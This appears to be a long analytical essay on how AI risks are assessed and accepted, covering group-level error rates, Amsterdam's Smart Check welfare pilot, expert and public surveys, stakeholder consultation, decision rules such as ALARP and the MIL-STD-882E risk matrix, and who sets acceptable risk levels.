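Critics of this argument point out that people without training often misjudge risk. Fry accepts that people's judgements depend on how close a danger is, whether they chose it and how much control they have over it, but adds that experts have biases too. *Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson, 2000) argues that because experts have been wrong before, a rational decision-maker allows for the possibility that they are wrong again. For somebody outside the field, the possibility of expert error may be a large part of the risk.

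Expert error doesn't make lay estimates accurate, but the argument doesn't depend on them. A claimant can report that a three-week delay meant missing the rent without knowing how many claims run late, and the city can count the late claims. Claimants can still be wrong about causes, for instance by blaming the software for a decision a case worker made alone, so an assessor should treat their reports as evidence to investigate.

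### What an average hides

Suppose two hypothetical systems each make 10 serious errors among 100,000 people. The first system's errors fall evenly across the population, while 9 of the second system's 10 errors fall on a group of 5,000 people.

| | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in total | 10 | 10 |
| Overall rate per 100,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Errors in the group of 5,000 | 0.5 on average | 9 |
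| Rate in that group, per 100,000 | 10 | 180 |
| Errors among the other 95,000 | 9.5 on average | 1 |
| Rate among the others, per 100,000 | 10 | About 1 |

A member of the small group faces 18 times as much risk from the uneven system as from the even one, while everyone else faces less. A report that gave only the overall rate would make the two systems look identical.

The argument that an assessor should look beyond the overall rate also depends on accepting that it matters who suffers the harm, not only how much harm there is. Hansson defends this with the example of a polluting factory in Sweden. Its economic benefits to the whole population may outweigh the total damage to health, but the neighbours bear all of that damage and receive only a small share of the benefits. Adding up the benefits and harms treats one person's loss as if another person's gain could cancel it.

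Someone who cares only about totals could reject this premise, but would have to accept some uncomfortable results. Hansson's entry *Risk* (2007) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing 100 people to a 1% chance each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so minimising expected deaths would mean exposing the one person.

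This argument supports breaking down errors by group. A statistician could do that without consulting anyone, but somebody has to choose which groups to compare and which errors to call serious. Fry argues that such choices reproduce existing judgements about whose interests matter, because whoever defines a risk also decides what counts as a bad outcome. Fry's examples include an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that disproportionately returned pictures of black women. Fry considers this a serious harm that can affect the course of people's lives, and argues that the EU's AI Act fails to recognise it.

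This seems too strong as a charge against the whole Act. The Act's high-risk class includes systems used in migration control and access to essential public services, and many of the people exposed to those systems have little money or political influence. But Fry is right that regulators are unlikely to measure a harm they haven't recognised. Even widely recognised harms may go unmeasured. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency, CNAF, had never audited its model for bias.

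#### The difficulty of weighing groups

Breaking down errors by group can produce false alarms. If the 100,000 people in the example belonged to 20 groups of 5,000 and the 10 errors fell at random, there would be about a 93% chance that at least one group had two or more errors, which is at least four times its expected share. Two errors in one group could therefore easily be due to chance, although nine almost certainly would not be.

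Even when the differences are real, somebody has to weigh one group against another. Suppose a third system makes only 6 errors, of which 4 fall on the group of 5,000. It harms four fewer people than the even system, but raises the small group's error rate from 10 to 80 per 100,000. Reasonable people could disagree about which system is better, and some would say that rights rule out certain trade-offs.

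This is a good objection to any claim that a breakdown by group settles the matter, but it does little to justify going back to the overall rate, which also involves weighing the groups. Choosing a system that way means assuming that an error matters equally whoever suffers it, and that errors concentrated on one group are no worse than errors spread across groups.

### What happened in Amsterdam

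Amsterdam checked how Smart Check treated different groups. The Pulitzer Center, an organisation that supports journalism, reports that the city revised the software because it gave biased results in testing. The city then wrote in the register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, such as age, nationality and country of birth. In that process, staff made the decisions, which had also been unequal.

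The live pilot went worse. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system. City officials found that it was still not fair and effective, according to an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, published on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) reports that the software also disproportionately flagged immigrants and parents, and that applicants often received no clear reason and had no effective way to contest the suspicion.

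A flag led to extra scrutiny rather than automatic refusal, and an employee always made the final decision. The findings therefore show that some groups were more likely to be investigated, but they don't show that more of their members wrongly lost benefits. The harm was probably closer to what the Danish interviewee described than to a loss of income.

The city's public account of the software is out of date. The register marks Smart Check as out of use, with an end date of September 2023. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists more equal treatment as an advantage and does not mention the result of the pilot. An applicant who looked up the software there would learn about the favourable analysis but not about the biases that led the city to abandon it.

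Further testing might not have prevented this. Hilde Weerts, a researcher on fairness in algorithms, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination is almost impossible to prevent completely, partly because people can only really establish it after it has happened. A short pilot limits how many people are affected before anyone discovers the discrimination. The people in the pilot still bear a risk so that the city can learn from the results, which raises the question of what the city owes them.

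### A say in risks that other people impose

The argument from legitimacy is that a system could wrong people by exposing them to a risk they have no control over, even if it had no hidden hazards and spread its errors evenly. Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by other people's actions, although good enough reasons can override that right. Justifying a risk to "Ms Smith" requires explaining why it is acceptable to expose her, not just why the risk is acceptable overall.

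The argument also depends on the premise that if a decision-maker has the power to impose risks without following any rules or answering to anyone, Ms Smith cannot obtain that explanation or challenge it. She therefore needs either a say in the decision or a way to hold the decision-maker to account.

Douglas and colleagues develop this point by defining ethical risk as the possibility that one stakeholder will fail in an ethical responsibility towards another. People are at ethical risk when they depend on someone else's decisions about an AI system. Failing in such a responsibility can be wrong even if it causes no harm, just as reckless driving is wrong even when the driver hits nobody. By this standard, a city that screened people secretly might wrong them even if every decision was correct.

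They use self-driving taxis to show when dependence becomes domination, in which one party has arbitrary power over another. Passengers depend on the company, but they chose to get in, and the company is accountable to them. Pedestrians and other drivers never agreed to share the road with its cars and can do little about it except campaign for a ban. Apart from traffic law, nothing limits what the company can impose on them.

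A welfare applicant is in some ways more like the pedestrian. People choose to apply, but someone who needs the money to live on can't realistically refuse, and can't get the same benefit from a competing city that uses different software. A city can still avoid domination without asking every applicant for consent. Douglas and colleagues consider power non-arbitrary when effective rules known to both sides limit it, or when the people exposed to it have authorised someone to decide for them and can hold that person accountable. Elected councils and appeals can therefore help prevent domination, provided that applicants know a system is screening them.

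#### Delay and capture

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if having a say meant having a veto, any resident could forbid everyone else to drive in their town, which would produce "a society of stalemates". Hansson instead proposes a fair exchange of risks, in which I may expose you to the danger of my driving because you may expose me to the danger of yours, and we both benefit from the arrangement. This reasoning justifies cars better than it justifies Smart Check, since few of the officials who approve a benefit check are likely to go through one themselves.

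Consultation can cause harmful delay even when the people consulted have no veto. Dong and colleagues describe faster decisions as the main promise of AI in welfare, because waiting for a payment can make hardship worse. If a city spends an extra year consulting people about a system that would speed up payments, claimants face longer waits during that year. This is a reason to match the length of a consultation to the severity of the possible harm and to how easily the city could reverse its decision.

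Consultation can also favour whoever is best organised. A software company can pay someone to attend every meeting, which a parent on benefits cannot do. Fry sees industry's influence in how people talk about risk-based regulation itself. Fry cites a 2021 report for Ernst & Young and Trilateral Research that presented such regulation as a way to protect the public without unduly impeding AI's benefits. Abandoning consultation would not end this influence, because large companies have other ways to reach officials.

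Hansson's roles partly remedy this. In *Beyond Safe Models*, Terren (2025) wants institutions that use AI to show who benefits and who bears the risks. A city could do this in a consultation by recording each participant's role next to their opinion. If a supplier considered an error rate acceptable, readers would see that the supplier benefits from the system and will never face its errors. The roles help less when the leaders of an advocacy group and the claimants they represent want different things. The city would have to ask claimants directly to discover that.

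## How far stakeholders disagree, and what consultation changes

Researchers have measured disagreement about AI risks among experts, between experts and the public, and among people who rate the same AI output. Disagreement is common, but its size depends heavily on who takes part and what the researchers ask.

### A panel of experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing everyone's ratings and reasons. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and answered up to three rounds between September and November 2025. Some came from a database of authors and conference attendees, while others came through colleagues or professional networks, or volunteered on a public form. Each needed at least two years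 in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk.

The study covered 24 kinds of risk over five years, and the experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five severity levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert who put 20 points on "catastrophic" estimated a 20% chance of harm on the scale of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

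These five risks had the highest average severity, on the assumption that organisations and governments add no new safeguards:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Average chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
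| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The order of these five means little because their average scores are almost equal. False information scored nearly as high on average as dangerous capabilities, but the experts thought it much less likely to cause a catastrophe and put more of their points on the middle of the scale.

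The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Even if organisations and governments made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the panel put five above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed sharply on how many points to assign to catastrophe. The average of 21.5% doesn't show this, because it could come from nearly all of them saying about 20%, or from a quarter saying 70% and the rest 5%. The experts also had different priorities. When each picked the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the experts chose them. Random picking would have given each risk 12.5%.

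The experts on the panel agreed more about who is vulnerable and who should act. They rated AI users and other affected people as the most vulnerable, and governance bodies, such as regulators, and developers of general-purpose models as the most responsible. But they agreed mainly on extreme cases, reaching consensus on 81% of the ratings of "extremely vulnerable" and only 14% of the ratings of "moderately vulnerable".

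Saeri and colleagues chose participants for their knowledge of AI risk, so they reserved no places for the people whom the panel judged most vulnerable. Of the 211 participants whose region the study gives, 79% came from Europe or North America, and only five came from Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be unusually worried about it. Specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, so the panel's probability estimates are better evidence of what worries specialists than of how likely a catastrophe is.

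The severity scale suits large dangers better than everyday ones. It puts financial losses under $10,000 at the lowest level. If a needless investigation caused a welfare claimant to miss a month's rent, that loss would get the lowest rating unless an expert added up the losses of many claimants.

### Experts and the public

The Delphi panel sounds alarmed, but surveys find AI researchers in general less worried than the public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) describes a 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, of more than 5,000 US adults and more than 1,000 experts who had published on AI. According to *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the experts. But similar shares of both groups wanted more control and regulation,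 as the Benton Institute's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* notes.

Americans have not become less worried since. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned (Pew Research Center, 2026). But concern is lower in many of 24 other countries (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026).

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, looked for the reasons behind the gap. They asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany, to rate short scenarios such as "AI creates many jobs". Each person rated 15 of 71 scenarios. On a scale from −100 to +100, the average ratings were:

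| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood that it will happen within ten years | +25.2 | +12.7 |
| Risk | +19.3 | +34.7 |
| Benefit | +15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did. In a statistical model of the overall ratings, benefit had about three times as much influence as risk for the experts, and about twice as much for the public. So an expert and a layperson who agreed on how risky and how useful a system was could still disagree about whether it was a good thing.

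Some of the gap could come from differences in exposure, because the question was about risk "for yourself personally", and an AI researcher may have less to fear from automation than a clerk does. But people may not have separated personal risk from risk to society. Their answers about risk to society followed their answers about personal risk so closely that Brauner and colleagues left the societal answers out of their analysis.

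People who build AI can also be pessimistic about its effects on society. Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public in 2025 and found that 46% of practitioners and 83% of the public saw AI's present effect as negative. For the longer term, the figures were 51% and 77%. Thirty-one percent of practitioners, but only 4% of the public, thought companies should be free to train models on copyrighted work without consent. Loakman and Lin note that practitioners may have a conflict of interest here, since faster development can help their careers. They recruited through mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so neither group represents a wider population.

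How worried experts seem compared with other people therefore depends partly on which experts the researchers choose. A hospital that reads "experts consider this risk low" should find out whether those experts study AI's harms, build AI products or treat patients.

### People who rate the same output

In a general survey, two people may disagree because they are picturing different kinds of AI. Researchers can avoid this by showing everyone the same output. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, had 637 people judge 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. The raters came from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and at least 20 of the groups rated each image. Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

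The differences between groups were modest. When raters judged how harmful an image was to themselves, a randomly chosen woman gave a higher score than a randomly chosen man with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability that a randomly chosen Black rater gave a higher score than a randomly chosen white rater was 0.57. When raters judged how harmful other people would find the image, these probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53, which suggests that exposure explains part of the disagreement.

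Even modest differences can change a decision about safety. Rastogi and colleagues simulated a common procedure in which a developer averages a handful of ratings to label an image safe or unsafe. They compared five ratings from one group with five from everyone else, and repeated this 100 times. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 that everyone else would probably have passed. The study used images that had divided earlier raters, so the share would probably be lower for ordinary images.

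Safety ratings also vary with raters' culture. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, found only eight safety datasets that recorded both the demographic traits and the geographic background of their raters. In six of them, cultural background helped predict the ratings even after the researchers accounted for traits such as age and gender. They estimate that about 10% of the items would pass as safe even though raters from one cultural group found them unsafe.

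But individuals within a group also differ widely. On average, culture accounted for only about 5% of the variation between raters. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes another chatbot safety dataset with equally low agreement, where demographic traits predicted little of the disagreement. A developer who adds one woman or one Brazilian to a panel learns what that person thinks, but would need many more raters to learn about the group.

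### Stakeholders simulated by a language model

Recruiting many people from many groups is expensive, so some researchers use language models to imitate them. Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Sees the Risk?*, did this for three uses of AI: detecting fraud, deciding whether a patient needs surgery, and driving a car. Their method had five steps:

1. GPT-4o listed the stakeholders, such as surgeons, patients and family members for the medical tool.
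2. The researchers wrote a one-line description of the use for each stakeholder and produced six rewordings of it.
3. An IBM tool, which also relies on a language model, predicted risks for each rewording from a standard catalogue.
4. A risk counted for a stakeholder only if the tool predicted it for every rewording, leaving aside rewordings that produced no risks at all.
5. A risk counted as a conflict if it applied to at least one stakeholder but not to all of them.

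| Use | Simulated stakeholders | Risks | Conflicts | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 8 | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| Self-driving car | 9 | 25 | 14 | 56% |
| Medical diagnosis | 9 | 47 | 10 | 21% |

The conflict rates are hard to interpret because a single dissenter is enough for a conflict. If each of nine stakeholders independently had a 10% chance of flagging a risk, there would be a conflict 61% of the time. Agreement is also ambiguous. If the tool predicted a risk for some rewordings but never for all of them, the method counted the risk for no stakeholder and recorded agreement. The low conflict rate for medical diagnosis may therefore partly reflect predictions that changed with the wording.

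No surgeon or patient took part, so the rates are not evidence of what either group thinks. Yadav and colleagues accept that simulated stakeholders may miss the complexity of real situations. When Rastogi and colleagues told a small language model to rate images as a member of a particular group would, its ratings correlated with that group's own at only about 0.23. Saakyan and colleagues also found that current models do not reliably stand in for human raters. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 language models agreed with one another more than people did about harmful stereotypes, so a simulation may understate real conflict.

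Simulation is more useful for finding questions to ask. Yadav and colleagues also generated the reasons behind each simulated judgement. One stakeholder might see no risk as long as a person reviews every decision, while another sees a risk despite the review. A hospital could then ask its patients whether they think review is enough. Saakyan and colleagues found that models can help identify the items on which cultures are likely to disagree, so that people can rate those first.

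### Facts, exposure and values

Suppose a city official thinks a welfare-fraud system like Amsterdam's Smart Check is low-risk, and a claimant thinks it is high-risk. They may disagree about a fact, such as how many of the applicants it flags are entitled to benefits. The city can settle this by carefully checking a random sample of flagged applications.

Stakeholders may instead agree on the facts but differ in how exposed they are to harm. If 1 in 50 claimants is investigated needlessly, the claimant could be that person, while the official almost certainly won't be. Better evidence can establish who is exposed, but the claimant will still have more to fear than the official unless the city changes the system.

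A third possibility is that they hold different values. The official might accept 20 needless investigations for each fraud the system catches, while the claimant might accept only two. Evidence can't show which limit is right, but it can sometimes make the difference irrelevant. If the system causes 30 needless investigations for each fraud it catches, both should reject it.

Saeri and colleagues similarly consider their experts' disagreement about who is vulnerable to be largely factual. They attribute disagreement about who is responsible largely to value judgments, such as how much blame a company deserves if it only supplied computing power. The chance of a catastrophe is a factual question, but there may be no past cases to count, so the evidence needed to settle it could arrive too late to be useful.

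An assessor can distinguish these sources of disagreement by giving both sides the same figures and asking them to rate the risk again. If their ratings converge, the disagreement was probably about facts. If they still differ, the assessor can ask each side what would change its rating. A claimant who answers "keep paying me during the investigation" is objecting to their exposure, which the city may be able to fix.

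### What consultation changes

Consultation can change the scale used to rate risks as well as the ratings themselves. Before their Delphi study began, Saeri and colleagues asked six experts to think aloud while trying out the severity scale. In the draft, a loss of $10 billion counted as catastrophic, but some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year, so the researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion. Without this change, the panel's estimates of catastrophe would probably have been even higher. Changing the threshold after the first round would have meant that experts rated the same risks on two different scales.

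Consultation with affected people seems to be less common. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews that found few AI risk frameworks include the views of affected communities. Critics object that organisations that do consult people often do so late, without paying them or giving them any power.

Consultation can change less when it happens late. By the time a city shows claimants a finished system, it has chosen the data and trained the model. Claimants might still improve the letter that tells people about an investigation, but they are unlikely to persuade the city to stop learning from biased old case files. Organisations can reply that people find it easier to comment on a working system than on a plan, which is a good reason to consult twice, once before choosing the data and again during a small pilot.

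Payment affects who can take part. Rastogi and colleagues paid their raters $22.50 for a task that took 37 minutes on average, while Brauner and colleagues' public participants received about one euro for roughly ten minutes. Many of the Delphi experts became co-authors of the paper. An unpaid consultation adds to the advantage of a supplier's staff, whose employer pays for their time. Payment might make participants reluctant to criticise the organisation that pays them, but an independent body could make the payments, and the supplier's staff have a much stronger financial interest.

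The most serious of the three complaints is that participants lack power. An organisation could ignore every objection and then advertise the consultation as a sign of public approval. It could even blame participants for failing to spot a problem. One Delphi expert warned against giving affected people responsibility for risks, because they "lack both the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce those risks.

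Giving every group a veto could end in stalemate. A more modest remedy would be to require the organisation to publish each group's rating next to its own and explain any difference before deployment. Journalists, regulators and courts could then check what it published, though the requirement would achieve little if nobody could penalise an organisation for a poor explanation.

### Ways of combining views

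An organisation that has consulted several groups still has to decide how to use their answers. Suppose five groups rate the severity of a needless benefit investigation on a scale of 1 to 5. Taxpayers give it 1, city officials and enforcement officers give it 2, and claimants and their partners give it 5.

| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | Hides the split between the groups |
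| Rating of the worst-off group | 5 | One group can decide the result by exaggerating |
| Recorded dissent | All five ratings, with reasons | Somebody still has to decide |
| Deliberation | New ratings after discussion | Takes time, and confident speakers may dominate |

No group gave the investigation a 3. The average also depends on how the city divides people into groups. If the city added the software supplier, which rated the harm at 1, the average would fall to 2.7 even though nothing had changed for claimants.

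A second problem with averaging is that it treats the steps on a scale as equal. On the Delphi scale, a risk that is certain to cause substantial harm has an average severity of 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm. Vei and colleagues avoid this by using only the order of the severity levels, but somebody still has to decide whose ordering to use.

Using the worst-off group's rating protects people whose ratings would be lost in an average, but it works badly with many small groups. If each of 30 groups had an independent 5% chance of flagging a harmless image by mistake, 79% of harmless images would get at least one flag. A developer could treat a flag as a reason to look more closely, and block the image only if more raters from the same group agreed.

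Deliberation is best suited to disagreements about facts, because people can correct one another's mistakes. The Delphi method is a written form of deliberation, and anonymity makes it harder for senior people to dominate. But the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study still disagreed about catastrophic harm after three rounds. People can also converge on a wrong answer.

Recording dissent is better for disagreements about values, because whoever accepts the remaining risk can see whom they are overruling and why. The city could also combine the two methods by first discussing the facts with all five groups and then recording any ratings that still differ. If claimants kept their rating of 5 because a delayed payment would mean missing rent, the city could continue payments during investigations and ask them to rate the harm again.

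## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides

Suppose the city keeps paying claimants during investigations, and the claimants lower their rating of the harm from 5 to 3. The city still has to decide whether a 3 is low enough to run the system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) separates risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk evaluation, which compares that estimate with a criterion the organisation chose beforehand. More analysis can't supply the criterion, because the criterion depends on how much harm people will put up with, and for what. The order matters because an organisation that chooses its criterion after seeing the estimate can pick one that the system meets.

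### Four decision rules

The main decision rules differ in what they compare a risk with. An invented example shows how much this matters. Each year, 10,000 patients send a health service photographs of suspicious moles, and 200 of them have skin cancer. General practitioners (GPs) decide who should see a skin specialist. The service could give this decision to an AI classifier, either alone or with a specialist who reviews the photographs the classifier is least sure about.

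| | GPs, as now | Classifier alone | Classifier with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Healthy patients sent to a specialist | 1,000 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Other patients whose cancer diagnosis comes late because of the longer queue | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Extra cost a year | None | None | £80,000 |

A fixed threshold rules out any risk above a set level. In American aviation, according to Ziosi and colleagues, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. If the health service set a limit of 10 missed cancers, both versions of the classifier would fail, and so would the GPs. If it applied the limit only to new technology, patients would be left with the GPs, who miss the most cancers. A threshold is easy to check, but somebody has to justify choosing 10 rather than 15.

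Under the rule "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, an organisation must reduce a risk further if it can do so at a reasonable cost. The specialist's review would prevent eight missed cancers for £80,000, or £10,000 each, so the service would probably have to add it. If a second reviewer cost £1 million and caught one more cancer, the service would not need to add one. Britain's nuclear regulator uses this rule. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, explains that operators have to show that the cost of any further reduction would be out of proportion to the benefit. ALARP usually applies to risks between two fixed limits. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

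A third rule, used by European transport regulators, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the current state of the art. Compared with the GPs, the classifier alone meets this standard, because it misses 20 cancers and they miss 30, so the rule gives the service no reason to pay for the review. But a better total can hide a worse result for a smaller group, such as patients with dark skin, and the classifier might not beat a specialist. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's.

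Finally, the service could weigh all the benefits against all the harms, including the longer queue. If it counts a late diagnosis as half as bad as a missed cancer, the 24 late diagnoses equal 12 missed cancers. The classifier alone prevents only 10, so it does more harm than good, while the classifier with review prevents 18 and is worth using. If a late diagnosis is as bad as a missed cancer, the service should keep the GPs. The other rules would account for the queue only if the service had counted late diagnoses among the risks. Weighing requires a value for every benefit and harm, and Ziosi and colleagues consider it poorly suited to decisions with great uncertainty or harms that can't be quantified.

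The same figures can therefore justify rejecting the classifier, using it alone or using it with a specialist. An organisation can combine the rules, for instance by setting an upper limit and applying ALARP below it, but must then decide which rule prevails when they conflict.

### The severity and frequency matrix

Organisations often lack figures as exact as these and sort hazards into categories instead. An influential scheme comes from the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E. It has four categories of severity. "Catastrophic" includes any death or a loss of at least $10 million, while "negligible" covers minor injuries and losses under $100,000. Each combination of severity and frequency has a risk level:

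| | 1: Catastrophic | 2: Critical | 3: Marginal | 4: Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B: Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C: Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D: Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E: Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Another level, F, is for hazards that no longer exist. A team can't reach it through training, warnings or protective equipment, because these leave the hazard in place.

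Khlaaf adapts the scheme to AI by widening the severity categories. "Critical", for example, also covers discrimination that may lead to mental or physical harm, and serious errors that affect many people. One example is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data did not properly represent some groups, so it is more likely to miss cancer on non-white skin. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B, meaning critical and probable. Khlaaf's matrix contains only the codes, but in the military version 2B is a High risk. The rating illustrates the method and is not based on a measured error rate.

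Another assessor could argue that missing a skin cancer is catastrophic because it can kill, which would change the rating to 1B, also High. But if safeguards later reduced the likelihood to remote, the second assessor would rate the risk Serious (1D) and Khlaaf would rate it Medium (2D). In the military system, that difference changes who decides whether to accept the risk.

### Who accepts the risk

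The military standard defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further safeguards. No cell of the matrix is acceptable or unacceptable in itself, and even a High risk can go ahead if a senior enough official accepts it. The standard leaves the naming of these officials to a separate instruction. Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a presentation on the standard's definitions, lists them:

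| Risk level | Who accepts the risk | Formal agreement of the user representative |
|---|---|---|
| High | Component Acquisition Executive, a top procurement official | Required |
| Serious | Program Executive Officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Required |
| Medium or Low | Program Manager | Not required |

The user representative is a command or agency, not an individual soldier, and must be at a level equivalent to that of the official who accepts the risk. During tests, it is the command responsible for the people and equipment exposed. That command has enough rank to delay a decision, but civilians have no such representative. A hospital copying this arrangement would need someone as senior as its medical director to speak for patients, because one patient on a large committee would not have comparable power.

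The Department of Defense also requires someone to accept the risk before each new exposure. Rodriguez explains that the 2012 standard dropped the term "residual mishap risk" because the term was associated with accepting a risk only once, which encouraged people to consider a hazard closed and stop trying to reduce it. Under the newer policy, the health service would have to accept the risk before piloting the classifier and again before using it nationally. If the pilot revealed more missed cancers than expected, someone would have to accept the revised risk too.

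### Why scores and coloured cells can mislead

Each cell of a risk matrix covers a wide range of probabilities and losses, so the matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose an organisation defines "remote" as a yearly chance of 0.01% to 0.1%, and "probable" as 1% to 10%. A 0.09% chance of losing $9 million is critical and remote, which makes it a Medium risk. A 1.1% chance of losing $150,000 is marginal and probable, which makes it Serious. But the average yearly loss is about $8,100 from the first hazard and $1,650 from the second. An organisation that dealt with Serious risks first would start with the hazard that has the smaller average loss.

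Some organisations replace the colours with a score by numbering the categories and multiplying the numbers. Khlaaf describes the risk index as the product of probability and severity, which makes sense for measured quantities but not for ranks. If severity runs from 1 to 4 and frequency from 1 to 5, with higher numbers worse, a frequent marginal hazard scores 10 and a remote catastrophic hazard scores 8. The financial limits in the military standard rise tenfold with each severity category, so an assessor could just as reasonably number severity 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The same marginal hazard would then score 50 and the same catastrophic hazard 2,000, which reverses their order.

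A team can also lower its ratings by dividing a hazard into smaller ones. If each frequency category covers a tenfold range, a 2B hazard across ten clinics might become ten 2C hazards, one per clinic. Each would be rated Serious instead of High, so a less senior official could accept all ten, even though the patients would be in as much danger as before.

A risk matrix is still useful for sorting hazards at first, because to fill it in a team has to list every hazard and state its beliefs about each. The matrix becomes misleading when the organisation treats a cell as a measurement or uses the matrix to compare hazards that fall close together.

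### Who sets the level

Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, and companies have to prove that they meet the standard. American nuclear operators have to show that a reactor's core would be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The French limit is ten times stricter. The two countries use similar technology, so the difference probably has more to do with how much risk each will tolerate than with what their engineers know.

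*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) cites an American rule that keeps the risk of death from reactor accidents below 0.1%. According to a note in the paper, this means 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans face, though it is easy to misread as a 0.1% chance of a fatal accident.

Wasil and colleagues want a similar system for advanced AI, in which regulators set risk limits and developers prove they stay below them. Their illustrative limits include a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unexpected economic shock. They don't specify the period these limits cover. If the first limit applied to each developer each year, ten developers at the limit would together create about a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a threat over ten years. A regulator would therefore have to set a limit for the whole industry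 as well as for each company.

Companies have mostly set their own risk limits for the most capable AI models, usually as levels of capability. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) call the choice of level an important political question that governments have left to the companies. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), classes a model as "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" one of the attacks on the company's list. The company promises to stop development if it can't reduce such a risk. Below that class, it weighs the risks against the benefits. So the company chooses the attacks, judges whether its model uniquely enables them and decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks, although it profits from release and outsiders bear much of the danger. A model might also escape the critical class because a competitor's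 model offers the same help, since its own help would then not be unique.

The reasons for letting companies decide how much danger other people should face are better reasons for regulators to rely on companies' evidence. Companies know their models best, and a limit in law could be out of date within months. Caputo and colleagues accept that the variety of company policies has allowed useful experiments. Aircraft manufacturers also know their products best, but the US aviation regulator still sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

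Since 2025, developers have had to explain their decisions more fully, but they still set most of the levels of acceptable risk themselves. The starting point was a 2024 summit in Seoul, where 16 developers signed safety commitments and 27 countries and the European Union signed a separate statement on AI risk. Companies then published safety frameworks, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recounts. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is more detailed. Developers that sign it should decide what risk they accept, leave a safety margin in case a model improves after testing or someone gets around its safeguards, and give their reasons for releasing a model. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) likewise recommends a buffer between the worst plausible failure and the level an organisation considers unacceptable.

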